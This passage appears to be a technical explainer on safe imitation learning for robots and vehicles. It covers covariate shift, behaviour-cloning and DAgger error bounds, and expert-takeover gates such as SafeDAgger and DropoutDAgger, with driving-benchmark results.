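# Safe imitation learning with known dynamics models or interactive experts, compared with disturbance injection

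## Why can a policy copied from a safe expert become unsafe?

Imitation learning methods train a robot or vehicle from examples of good behaviour, without hand-written rules or a numerical reward. The person or program that supplies the examples is the expert, also called the supervisor or demonstrator. Training produces a policy, a function that takes in the current state (for example, a car's position, speed and camera image) and returns an action. The policy being trained is the learner, also called the novice or imitator.

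The simplest method of imitating an expert is behaviour cloning. An engineer records the states the expert encounters and the action the expert takes in each, then uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the action from the state. After the recording ends, the learner has no further contact with the expert or the environment.

Suppose an engineer trains a policy to copy a driver who never leaves the centre of the lane. In every recorded state the car points along the road, and the right action is to follow the bend or hold the wheel still. During a rollout (a run of the policy on a real road or in a simulator), the policy at some point steers half a degree too far to the left. This error is harmless by itself, but it leaves the car 20 centimetres off centre and pointing slightly towards the verge, a state that appears in no recording. The policy still has to return a steering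 angle, and nothing in its training determined what that angle should be. If it holds the wheel straight, as was right in the recorded states, the car keeps drifting further from the data. The driver could have corrected the drift with a slight turn of the wheel, but the recordings contain no such correction because the driver never needed one.

Covariate shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states that the learner's own actions lead to. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Pomerleau saw it in an early self-driving car, which steered towards the edge of the road and could not recover. The paper splits the learner's error on its own rollouts into the loss, which is its error on the expert's states, and the shift, which is the extra error from reaching other states. A perfect copy would have no shift, since it would never leave the expert's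 path. Real copies are imperfect, and more demonstrations of the same kind help slowly. In an experiment with a wheeled robot among obstacles, *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) found that some of the dangerous states close to the obstacles were still missing from the recordings as the number of demonstrations grew.

Current driving models fail in a way that drift would produce. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 433 scenes in a simulator that reconstructs real streets. Every model that wasn't trained in the simulator left the road or its route 2.5 to 3.8 times as often as it had an at-fault front collision. The unfamiliar look of the simulated images probably contributes to these departures too.

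### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let a task last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as possible). Write J for the total cost that a policy incurs on average over the whole task. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits; a test on held-back demonstrations would measure this number. Then

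J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound contains T² because a mistake can happen at any of T steps and can affect every step after it. Over T steps on the expert's path, the probability of at least one mistake is at most Tε. After a mistake, the learner may reach a state unlike any in its data, where ε does not limit its error rate. In the worst case it acts wrongly at every remaining step, which adds up to T mistakes. Multiplying T by Tε gives the bound. An image classifier with error rate ε makes only Tε mistakes on average over T photographs, because a mistake on one photograph does not change the next.

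With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the learner would take an average of one wrong action per run if mistakes did not affect later steps. The bound allows 100² × 0.01 = 100 units of extra cost. No step can cost more than 1, so no policy can incur more than 100 units in 100 steps, and even a policy that steered at random would satisfy the bound. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about a learner that agrees with the expert 99% of the time. At ten decisions a second, the rate in Gao and colleagues' tests, 100 steps last ten seconds. For the bound to fall to one unit over those steps, the learner could err in only one of every 10,000 expert states.

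The bound is a maximum, and the expected cost can be well below it. If the learner has an independent 1% chance of erring at each step and incurs the full cost at every step from its first mistake onwards, the expected total is about 37. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a milder example from sequence prediction, whose formula gives about 29 mistakes for the same numbers. But a learner can reach the bound. If it always errs at the first step and would match the expert in the other 99 states, its average error is 1%, yet its total cost is 100 units if it cannot recover from that first mistake.

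Later theory has both weakened and strengthened this result. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic growth comes partly from how engineers train the clone. If they use a logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner more when it gives the expert's action less probability, the extra cost grows only linearly with the length of the task. This holds for a deterministic expert and a learner that applies the same policy at every time step, and the proof assumes that the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, which scaled the rewards to remove the effect of task length, the gap between learner and expert did not widen as the task got longer.

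The T²ε bound is useless for steering a car. A steering angle is a real number that a clone will almost never reproduce exactly, so the probability of "a different action" is close to 1 at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, with continuous actions, the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves, as long as the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. The proof constructs two pairs, each of a system and an expert, that cannot be told apart from the demonstrations alone. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would imitate the expert poorly, and a policy that imitates well destabilises one of the two. In the paper's simulation of such a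 system, applying no control did better in the long run than every learned policy.

Policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking), or that draw their actions from a diffusion model, can avoid this negative result. For unstable systems no choice of policy helps, but plain cloning still works if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of states. The negative result also assumes that the learner does not know the system's dynamics and cannot query the expert. For a vehicle, the negative result seems more relevant than the other analysis, although the walking robot also has continuous actions and its clones did well. How often real systems come near the exponential case is an empirical question.

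### Matching the expert, doing the task, staying out of trouble

"Cost" has so far meant anything undesirable. Papers on safe imitation often combine three aims under the term: matching the expert's actions, performing the task, and staying out of a failure set, which is the set of states that count as failure. For Ciftci and colleagues' wheeled robot, this set consists of the obstacles, and for their taxiing aircraft, it is every position 10 metres or more from the runway centreline. As Ciftci and colleagues point out, some methods define safety as a small deviation from the expert, which is different from avoiding a failure set.

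Imitating the expert, avoiding collisions and completing the drive are separate aims, as a toy example shows. A straight road, 100 steps long, has one concrete post in the middle. The expert holds the wheel straight at 99 steps and swerves right at the one step where it must avoid the post. A learner that always holds the wheel straight has an imitation error of only 1% on the recorded states, but it hits the post on every run. A learner that swerves left at the post has the same 1% error and never crashes. A learner that stays parked also never crashes, but it doesn't reach the end of the road.

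Driving benchmarks show the same separation with real planners. An open-loop test compares a planner's intended path with the human driver's path and never lets the planner drive. A closed-loop test lets it drive and scores the outcome. *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving* (2024) gives both scores, out of 100, for five planners on the nuPlan benchmark:

| Planner | Type | Imitation of the human route (open loop) | Driving among reacting traffic (closed loop) |
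|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 82 | 54 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 |
| IDM | rule-based | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | sampling-based | 42 | 92 |

The planners that imitate best drive worst in comparisons that include planners that aren't learned, but among learned systems alone the relation is weak. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven methods, a small sample, and found no significant correlation between distance from the human path and driving score (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest distance, 0.73, and completed 9.54% of its routes without an infraction, while Hydra-NeXt, at 0.92, completed 48.20%. An older comparison of 45 models by Codevilla and colleagues, summarised in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), found a correlation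 of only 0.39 between mean squared error and success, but correlations above 0.6 for some other error measures.

Scoring plans for collisions and road departures, instead of distance from the human, helps predict closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues found that scores on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark of this kind, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight methods. Even so, the planner DrivoR, which scores 93.7 out of 100 on NAVSIM, failed 217 of the 433 closed-loop scenes in Gao and colleagues' test. Part of that gap must come from the simulator, which DrivoR had never seen. A comparison within one model family avoids this problem. When Gao and colleagues trained their own policy for longer on human logs, it reached the lowest open-loop error in its family but added more at-fault failures than any other human-log variant they tried, although the change in overall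 score was within the noise.

In their results on the HUGSIM benchmark, openpilot, a production driver-assistance model that they ran with its original weights, had the best collision score of the seven models but the lowest route completion, 0.217. It often stalled, which inflated its collision score, much as staying parked would. Collision rates therefore need to be reported with a measure of task performance.

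### Dynamics models and simulators

Whether anyone can compute in advance which states lead to failure depends on what they know about the physics. A dynamics model is a rule that gives the next state for any current state and action. An analytical model states that rule as explicit equations. For the wheeled robot, with position (x, y), heading θ, speed v and turning rate ω, Ciftci and colleagues write

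dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω,

with v fixed at 1 metre per second and ω at most 1 radian per second in either direction. These lines already imply that the tightest turn has a radius of 1 metre. A robot that heads straight at a long wall from less than a metre away will therefore hit it, whatever the policy does, and one can establish this without moving the robot.

A simulator also produces next states, but the engineer can only run it, and even a thousand runs may miss the worst case. Equations permit statements about all states at once, to the extent that they are accurate. Ciftci and colleagues used both in their taxiing experiment. They ran the aircraft in the flight simulator X-Plane, which supplied the camera images, and did their safety calculations on three short equations. Behaviour cloning requires neither a simulator nor equations. Ross and colleagues assume that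 the dynamics are unknown and too complex to calculate with, so the only way to find out which states a policy reaches is to run it.

While the system operates, model predictive control (MPC) uses a dynamics model to plan a short way ahead, executes only the first action of the plan, and then plans again from the resulting state. It can safeguard a learner or serve as the expert. In the wheeled-robot experiment, MPC was the expert and traded off distance to the goal, contact with obstacles and control effort.

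### Safety during training and safety after deployment

A method can be safe while the learner trains and unsafe once it is in use, or the other way round. In behaviour cloning, the expert acts throughout the recording, so data collection is as safe as the expert, and the risk begins when the cloned policy takes over. In Ciftci and colleagues' hardware test, a human pilot flew a small quadrotor to collect the demonstrations. The cloned policy then collided in 20% to 80% of its flights, depending on the layout of the obstacles, with only five flights per layout. DAgger moves some of the risk into training, because it lets the learner act while the expert labels the states it reaches. Laskey and colleagues warn that a physical robot may visit dangerous states in the process. A crash on a road does more harm than one in a simulator, which only wastes computing time.

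Ciftci and colleagues classify methods as design-time or deployment-time according to when they intervene. Their own method is design-time because it disturbs the expert during the demonstrations, but its purpose is to make the policy crash less after deployment. The disturbances make the demonstrations more dangerous, since the expert has to recover from them. A safety filter intervenes at deployment, replacing the policy's action when failure threatens, and does not change how the data is collected.

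Each remedy requires something that plain cloning does not. Reachability analysis, robust control and safety filters need a dynamics model good enough to compute which states are safe. DAgger and its successors need an expert available during training to label the states the learner reaches or to take over the controls. Disturbance injection needs demonstrations in which added disturbances push the system off the expert's course, so that the recordings show how the expert brings it back.

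## How does DAgger use an expert during training, and what does it guarantee?

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) lets the learner act and asks the expert for the right action in every state the learner reaches. This provides examples of recovering from mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations lack. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger in 2011, and papers from 2026 still compare new interactive methods with it.

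### The algorithm step by step

1. The engineer trains a first policy on the expert's demonstrations, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The system runs for T steps under a mixture of expert and learner. At each step the expert controls it with probability β and the learner with probability 1 − β.
3. The expert labels every state in that run with the action it would have taken there.
4. The engineer adds these labelled states to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
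5. The engineer repeats steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, tests the resulting policies and keeps the best.

Suppose a cloned driving policy drifts 20 centimetres towards the verge. The expert labels that state with a slight turn back to the centre, but the car does not make the turn because the learner is steering. The car drifts further, and the expert labels the next, worse state as well. After retraining, the policy has examples of corrections at several distances from the centre. In the next round it drifts less and reaches different states, which the expert also labels.

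In the first round β is 1, so only the expert drives. Afterwards the engineer can set β to 0 immediately or lower it gradually, for instance to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds tends to zero. Ross and colleagues included the mixture because an early policy makes many mistakes and reaches states that a better policy will never see, so labels there are partly wasted. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that the mixture is also safer, because the expert takes most of the actions while the learner is still unreliable. This protection is weak, since chance decides who controls each step and the learner may well be driving when the car nears the edge of the road.

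### Follow-The-Leader and "no regret"

The proof of DAgger's guarantee treats the algorithm as a player in online learning, a branch of machine learning that studies repeated decisions under losses nobody can predict. In each round the player commits to a policy, then finds out how much loss every policy would have incurred in that round, and chooses again. The player's regret after N rounds is its own average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight and used in every round:

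regret = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π).

Here πᵢ is the player's policy in round i, and ℓᵢ(π) is the loss of policy π in that round. An algorithm has "no regret" if this difference tends to zero as N grows. A no-regret algorithm may still have high losses if no single policy would have done well.

DAgger retrains on all the data from earlier rounds, which amounts to Follow-The-Leader, the strategy of always choosing the policy with the lowest total loss so far. The loss ℓᵢ is the policy's disagreement with the expert on the states of round i. Unusually for online learning, the learner's choice of policy determines the states on which it will incur the next loss.

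Follow-The-Leader does not have vanishing regret in every game. With only two policies available, the losses can alternate so that the leader after each round is the worse choice in the next. Ross and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Once there is a lot of data, one more round moves this point only slightly. The squared error of a linear controller, with a penalty on large weights, is strongly convex, but the error of a deep network is not strongly convex in its weights, so the no-regret property is an assumption for most current policies.

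Low regret implies that DAgger finds a good policy. Once β is zero, each policy πᵢ incurs its loss on states that it reached itself. Low regret means that the average of these losses is close to ε, the lowest average disagreement with the expert that any single policy could have achieved on all the states visited during training. At least one of the N policies must do as well as the average, so that policy imitates the expert well in the states it reaches when it acts on its own, which behavior cloning does not guarantee.

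This ε differs from the one in the T²ε bound for cloning, which counts mistakes on the expert's states. It may be larger, because the policy has to be right near the verge as well as in the centre of the lane. The theory does not guarantee that ε will be small. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also notes that the bounds depend on the loss the learner can achieve in the states it visits, and do not guarantee good performance from a given amount of data.

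### How much one mistake costs

Suppose that the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then controls the system until the end of the task. The mistake costs the difference between this run and one in which the expert acts from the same state without the wrong action. Let u be the largest such difference over all time steps, all actions and all states that the learner can reach. Later papers measure the same thing with a recoverability constant, which they write as μ. Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds DAgger finds a policy for which

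J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a term that does not grow with T. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 5, the main term is 5 × 100 × 0.01 = 5 units of extra cost. The T²ε bound for cloning allows 100 for the same T and ε.

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. At each stage, the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the learner's action at that step differs from the expert's, and it then adds at most u. The probability that the actions differ, averaged over the steps of the learner's own run, is at most ε, so all T replacements together add at most uTε.

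The theorem requires a large number of rounds, N. With unlimited runs per round, N would have to grow roughly as uT, which is 500 in the example. With a fixed number of runs per round, the proof requires N to grow as u²T², or 250,000 before constants, although Ross and colleagues thought a sharper analysis might reduce this. Their experiments used 20 rounds, so the theorem explains why DAgger can work but is a poor guide to how many rounds it needs in practice.

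This guarantee fails for a steering angle for the same reason as the T²ε bound, because it counts actions that differ from the expert's. If the loss is the squared steering error, the theory bounds the average of that error on the learner's own states, but it does not bound crashes.

### At the edge of a cliff

u depends on the task and on the expert's skill at recovering. It stays small if the expert can return within a few steps to the states it would have been in anyway. On an ordinary straight road, a driver who takes over from a drifting learner can usually do this.

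If the road instead runs along the edge of a cliff, one wrong turn at the first step sends the car over, and the expert cannot recover. Every remaining step has a cost of 1, so u is about T. With T = 100, the main term is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, the same as the bound for cloning. Because u is the worst case over all reachable states, a single cliff anywhere on the route is enough to make it this large, even if mistakes elsewhere add almost no cost.

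Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, also point out that DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad, whether they move the car by a centimetre or over the edge of a cliff. Suppose the expert always steers straight once the car has left the road. Its actions after the fall are then very easy to imitate, so a policy that drives off at once could have a lower error than one that stays on the road but imitates the expert imperfectly there.

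AggreVaTe remedies this by training the learner on the cost of actions. The learner drives until a random moment, then the system tries some action, and the expert completes the task. The total cost from that moment on becomes the training example, and the learner is meant to prefer actions after which the expert's remaining cost is low. An action that leads over the cliff rightly gets a very high cost, but to obtain that number, either the system has to try the action and fall, or the expert has to estimate the cost without trying it.

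AggreVaTe can also mislead a learner that is much worse than the expert. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a short, narrow road runs between two cliffs, and a longer road is safe. The expert can drive the short road safely, so turning onto it has a low cost. The learner therefore learns to take the short road, even if none of its available policies can stay on it and some could reach the goal by the longer road.

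### What the guarantee leaves out

DAgger's theorem bounds the expected cost of the best policy found, but it does not limit failures during training.

The bound also applies only to the average extra cost. An average of 5 can mean 5 units on every run, or 100 units on one run in 20 and none on the others. Only some of the N policies need to satisfy the bound, so the engineer has to find a good one by testing, which requires more runs with policies that may fail. Choosing one of the N policies at random for each run preserves the guarantee on average, but it keeps the bad early policies in use.

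### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in two video games, where a crash does no harm. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human supplied the steering labels. The learner was a linear controller that set the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere, and the experimenters' set-up returns it to the centre when it does. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

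After five rounds, DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. Cloning did not improve with more laps of ordinary demonstrations, because most of the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. SMILe, an earlier interactive method that switches at random between policies from different rounds, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner chose which of four buttons to press, using about 27,000 yes-or-no features of the recent screen and Mario's recent actions. Stages averaged 4,200 to 4,300 distance units in length. After 20 rounds with 5,000 labelled states each, DAgger's policy covered 2,980 units when β dropped to zero after the first round and 3,030 when β halved in every round. The clone did much worse,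 often getting stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so the recordings never showed how to get free.

The small advantage of halving β may come from the same situation. When only the learner acted, the early rounds produced many copies of one state, with Mario pressed against a wall. An expert who occasionally took over freed him, so the run reached other states. Keeping the expert involved much longer, with β falling by only 10% per round, slowed learning.

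DAgger had a smaller effect in a third test, on handwritten words, where it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The learner identified each letter partly from its guess for the previous one. Only that part of the input depended on its earlier decisions, so there was little covariate shift to correct.

These 2011 results used linear models and are best read as a demonstration of the mechanism. The learners also could not have copied their experts perfectly, which matters for the later theory. A linear controller working from a tiny image could not match a human player, and the Mario learner did not see the internal state that its expert used.

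### The argument that interaction brings no general gain

For more than a decade, the usual argument for DAgger was that its error bound grows with T, while the bound for cloning grows with T². In 2024, Foster and colleagues removed much of this advantage by proving a linear bound for cloning with a logarithmic loss.

Their argument counts the runs that contain a mistake, where the older analysis counted mistakes per step. Until the first disagreement, a learner and a deterministic expert are in the same states. The probability that a run contains at least one disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, and demonstrations by the expert are enough to estimate it. Let R be the largest total cost that a run can have. The learner's expected extra cost is then at most R times this probability. Training with the logarithmic loss on n demonstrations brings the probability down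 to about log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. T does not appear in it. Up to constant factors, the two guarantees are:

- cloning with logarithmic loss: R log|Π| / n
- DAgger: uT log|Π| / n

If the cost of each step is at most 1, then R = T, and DAgger's bound is lower only if u is less than 1. With u = 5, it is five times as high as the other bound. Both bounds are upper limits, so a higher one does not mean DAgger performs worse.

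No interactive algorithm can improve on the first bound in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which the expert recovers easily (u = 1). Every algorithm for this problem, interactive or not, has an expected extra cost of at least a constant times T/n, even if it knows the dynamics. For experts who choose their actions at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² again, even with interaction.

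The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every time step. If it learns a separate policy for each step, DAgger does better, because u replaces R in the bound. The result also measures expert effort in complete runs, whether the expert drives them or labels them afterwards. It rules out only a gain that holds for every problem. Foster and colleagues expected interaction to help in particular cases and gave some constructed examples. In one, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A clone has to learn the complicated rule from many demonstrations, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction from a few runs.

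### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Most of the replies drop one of these assumptions. The most natural one to drop is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. For example, a policy with one front camera lacks the information a human driver gets from hearing the road and looking over a shoulder.

Methods are hard to compare in this situation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) notes that existing guarantees use incomparable definitions of the learner's error, and that converting one into another often adds a factor that depends on T. According to *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), even an expert who answers every query does not make imitation computationally efficient unless the problem has further structure. Without that structure, the computation may take too long even when a reasonable amount of data can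 be enough.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin, Foster and colleagues (2026) found one such structure. Their learner has to represent the expert's value function instead of the expert's policy. This function gives the expected total reward from taking an action and then letting the expert continue, so u is the largest difference in this value between the expert's action and any other. The value function can be much simpler than the policy. For example, a driver may choose between two equally good lanes for reasons nobody else can reconstruct, but the value function only has to give both lanes the same value.

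The interactive algorithm OVI provably matches the expert's performance if the learner can represent the value function, even if it cannot represent the policy. The number of expert queries is polynomial in T, though the degree is high. No algorithm can do this efficiently without interaction, because in one family of two-step problems with only two candidate value functions, the number of demonstrations must grow with the number of states. The theory assumes a finite set of actions.

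Although the theorems favor interaction, DAgger had the same weakness as cloning in experiments on four simulated control tasks. The expert was a neural network with 64 neurons per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. With 64 neurons, cloning and DAgger both did well in all four tasks, but both got worse as the learner's network shrank. OVI still performed well at the smallest size because it combined interaction with value functions. DAgger tries to match the expert's actions, so it did not get this benefit.

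### When the expert makes mistakes

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops a different assumption by making the expert noisy. At each step, the expert takes a random action with probability η and otherwise follows a good policy, which the learner should match.

With η = 5%, only about 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain no random action (0.95¹⁰⁰). In the others, the expert may leave the good path early, and the rest of the recording then gives little information about the later part of that path. If the learner drives and the expert only labels, a random answer spoils one label but does not steer the car. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations must grow exponentially with T, while the number of interactive runs needs to grow no faster than T². Disturbance injection also perturbs the expert's executed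 actions, but it records the intended actions as labels, so the proof does not apply to it directly.

These theorems assume that the learner is given the rate and pattern of the expert's errors. A second version does not need this information if the good policy is deterministic, errors are not too frequent and no single wrong action is too likely. The experiments used language models, not vehicles. In one, a small model was trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 in explicit steps, from an expert with a 20% chance of error at each step. The new method reached perfect accuracy. Cloning learned nothing, and neither did two standard interactive methods, even after more than a million queries. With an error-free expert, cloning learned fastest, as the 2024 theory would suggest.

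### When each label has a price

In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) assume a deterministic expert whose policy the learner can represent, as Foster and colleagues do, but they count labelled states instead of complete runs. In STAGGER, their variant of DAgger, the learner completes a run, the expert gives the right action for one randomly chosen state from it, and the learner updates its policy before the next run. Labelling a whole run at once is less efficient because the learner cannot use the first label until the expert has given the last.

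After N labels, STAGGER's extra cost is at most about uT log|Π|/N. For cloning, N labels make up N/T demonstrations, and the bound is RT log|Π|/N. STAGGER's bound is lower by a factor of R/u, which is 20 if R = 100 and u = 5. An interactive label is usually more expensive than a recorded one, since someone has to interrupt the expert. If it is C times as expensive, interaction has the better guarantee for the same labeling budget as long as C is well below R/u. At the edge of a cliff, u is about as large as R, so the advantage disappears here too.

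Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated walking and running robots, with tasks of 1,000 steps. On several of them it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, although the gains were smaller on the easier ones. These results are encouraging, but they do not test the theorem because the robots have continuous actions, which the theory does not cover.

The same paper gives its own cliff example, in which neither cloning nor STAGGER does well. The expert drives along the edge, where any wrong action is fatal, and occasionally moves onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, and a learner that does not know the way out stays there for the rest of the run. The expert never enters the rest area, so the clone has no example of how to leave it. STAGGER could query the expert for the way out, but its early policies fall off the edge before they have learned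 to drive along it.

A hybrid of the two methods solves the problem by learning the edge from demonstrations, after which it needs only a few queries to learn the way out of the rest area. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, cloning performed poorly even when its demonstrations covered 80% of the slope. The hybrid learned much faster than either method when it started from 800 recorded states, but with only 200 it still had to learn parts of the edge by itself. On the simulated robots, a hybrid with a suitable share of demonstrations did best when each interactive label counted as two recorded ones.

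Li and Zhang assume throughout that there is no penalty for running the learner. But STAGGER needs a complete run for every label, and many of its early runs near the cliff end in a fall.

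## Can handing control back to the expert make DAgger's training safe?

DAgger has two drawbacks on a real machine. A half-trained learner controls the machine, and the human expert, who isn't driving, has to say what the right action would be without feeling its effects.

Letting the expert take over when the learner gets into trouble could help with both. A gate is the rule that decides when control passes between them during training. It may compare the learner's action with the expert's, estimate how familiar the current state is, or leave the decision to a person. Gates have reduced failures in some tests, but none guarantees safe training, because a gate can miss a dangerous state or react too late for the expert to help.

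### Labelling actions without feeling their effect

A driver turns the wheel, sees how the car responds and adjusts. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, note that DAgger removes this feedback when the car executes only the learner's actions (β = 0). If β is higher, the car executes the driver's actions at some steps and the learner's at others, which feels like a delay in the steering. People adapt to such delays, often by overcorrecting, so their labels stop matching their normal driving. Switching can also destabilise a vehicle that either policy alone would keep stable. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that constant labelling easily exhausts a human operator.

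Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested how much this matters. They call ordinary demonstration human-centric sampling and what DAgger does robot-centric sampling. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four, using images from an overhead camera. The arm succeeded if the centre of at least one object ended up 10 centimetres or more from all the others.

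Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and corrected 40 of the robot's own runs, in an order that varied between students. To correct a run, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to mark what the robot should have done. The networks trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of tests, while those trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 corrected runs succeeded in about 40%.

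To find out whether the labels were the problem, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to give five demonstrations each, then reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The two sets of commands had a correlation of 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it. The states were the same both times, so the students were inconsistent even where they had just shown they could do the task. Some of the mismatch may come from using a mouse instead of a game controller, rather than from the missing feedback.

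The corrected runs were probably also harder to learn from. The robot's mistakes had put it in positions where it had to back up or change direction sharply, which rarely happened in the demonstrations. On held-out runs from their own datasets, the robot-centric policies had an average error of 3.4 millimetres in extension, compared with 2.1 for the human-centric ones, although the standard error of the first figure was 1 millimetre.

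Simulations that use a program as the expert test DAgger without the difficulty human experts have. In 100 random grid worlds, DAgger did better than cloning when the learner was a linear model, but deep decision trees reached the expert's performance equally fast with either method. This remained true when 30% of the labels were random. In another simulation, a linear learner had to steer a point mass that became four times as heavy in one region, where the expert used a different controller. DAgger's early runs strayed into that region, and it never converged because no single linear policy could fit both controllers. The cloned policy stayed where the mass was light and matched the expert.

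Laskey and colleagues also constructed a case in which DAgger settles on the worse of two policies even with unlimited data. In their informal version, a car takes a muddy road at a fork and then drives on the mud just as the expert would, so its total disagreement with the expert is low. In the formal example, DAgger settles on the worse policy only if an unlucky first batch of demonstrations favours it. The example does not contradict DAgger's guarantee, which compares policies on the states visited during training.

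These results support takeovers. When a person takes the wheel after the learner has drifted, they drive normally from there, so the recording shows a real recovery from a state the learner reached.

### SafeDAgger's limit on steering error

Zhang and Cho called their method SafeDAgger. They trained a classifier to predict whether the learner's steering would differ too much from the expert's, using features that the learner's network had already computed from the camera image. The rule is:

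expert drives if the predicted answer to "(learner's steering − expert's steering)² > τ" is yes; otherwise the learner drives.

They set τ to 0.0025, so that roughly a fifth of the initial training examples counted as unsafe. This permits a steering difference of 0.05, which is 2.5% of the full range from −1 to 1. The classifier makes its prediction without the expert's answer. Only the states it flags go to the expert for labelling and into the training set. The engineer retrains both networks after each round.

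The experiment used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a rule-based program that knew the positions of all the cars. A clone trained only on this program's driving drove poorly by itself. With the gate, it drove perfectly, and the expert was in control 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner could also drive perfectly without the gate in tests of up to three laps per track. It improved faster than a learner trained with ordinary DAgger on the same number of new labels.

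The program could take over instantly and never got tired, so this experiment is weak evidence about human takeovers. A human driver would need at least one second of warning. In one extra run, Zhang and Cho trained the classifier to predict the learner's deviation one second ahead and saw a similar trend.

SafeDAgger keeps most of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if the threshold τ rises gradually over the rounds. Once τ is larger than any error the learner makes, the expert never takes over and the method is ordinary DAgger with β = 0. The proof therefore depends on eventually removing the expert's protection, but τ was fixed in the experiments.

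Like DAgger's training loss, this rule doesn't account for the consequences of an error. A difference of 2.5% is harmless in the middle of a wide, empty road but may be enough to hit a barrier at the edge. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) concludes that any single threshold is too strict far from danger or too lax close to it. SafeDAgger's measure also leaves out braking, so a learner that drives straight at a stationary car without braking has zero error if the expert would have braked while steering straight.

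### Uncertainty as a warning

DropoutDAgger tries to detect unfamiliar states, those unlike the training data, with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Engineers normally use it only in training, but Menda and colleagues leave it on and run the network N times on the same observation. The resulting actions should be close together in a familiar state and scattered in an unfamiliar one. The learner acts if

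(number of its N actions within distance τ of the expert's action) / N ≥ p.

With N = 10 and p = 0.6, for example, at least six of the ten actions have to be close to the expert's. If they are, the system executes the average of all ten.

The main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with τ = 0.3 and p = 0.6. Averaged over 50 episodes, the learner and expert together earned about as much reward during DropoutDAgger training as the expert alone. Ordinary DAgger and SafeDAgger's distance rule both lowered this combined reward. The DropoutDAgger learner still improved about as fast as theirs, and the result held when the learner's observations were noisy.

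Menda and colleagues call the combined reward "safety performance", but a robot can earn a lower reward just by running more slowly, which is not necessarily a failure. They also chose the thresholds by trying many values, and on a real robot each value would require more runs with an untrained learner. Their second test, in which a simulated car had to leave a room using noisy range measurements, is closer to a driving problem. DropoutDAgger kept the car safe and learned best. The distance rule was also safe but learned more slowly.

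A year later Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, replaced dropout with an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained for the same task. The learner's action is the average of their outputs. It acts only if both of these conditions hold:

- (average action − expert's action)² ≤ τ
- variance of the networks' actions ≤ χ

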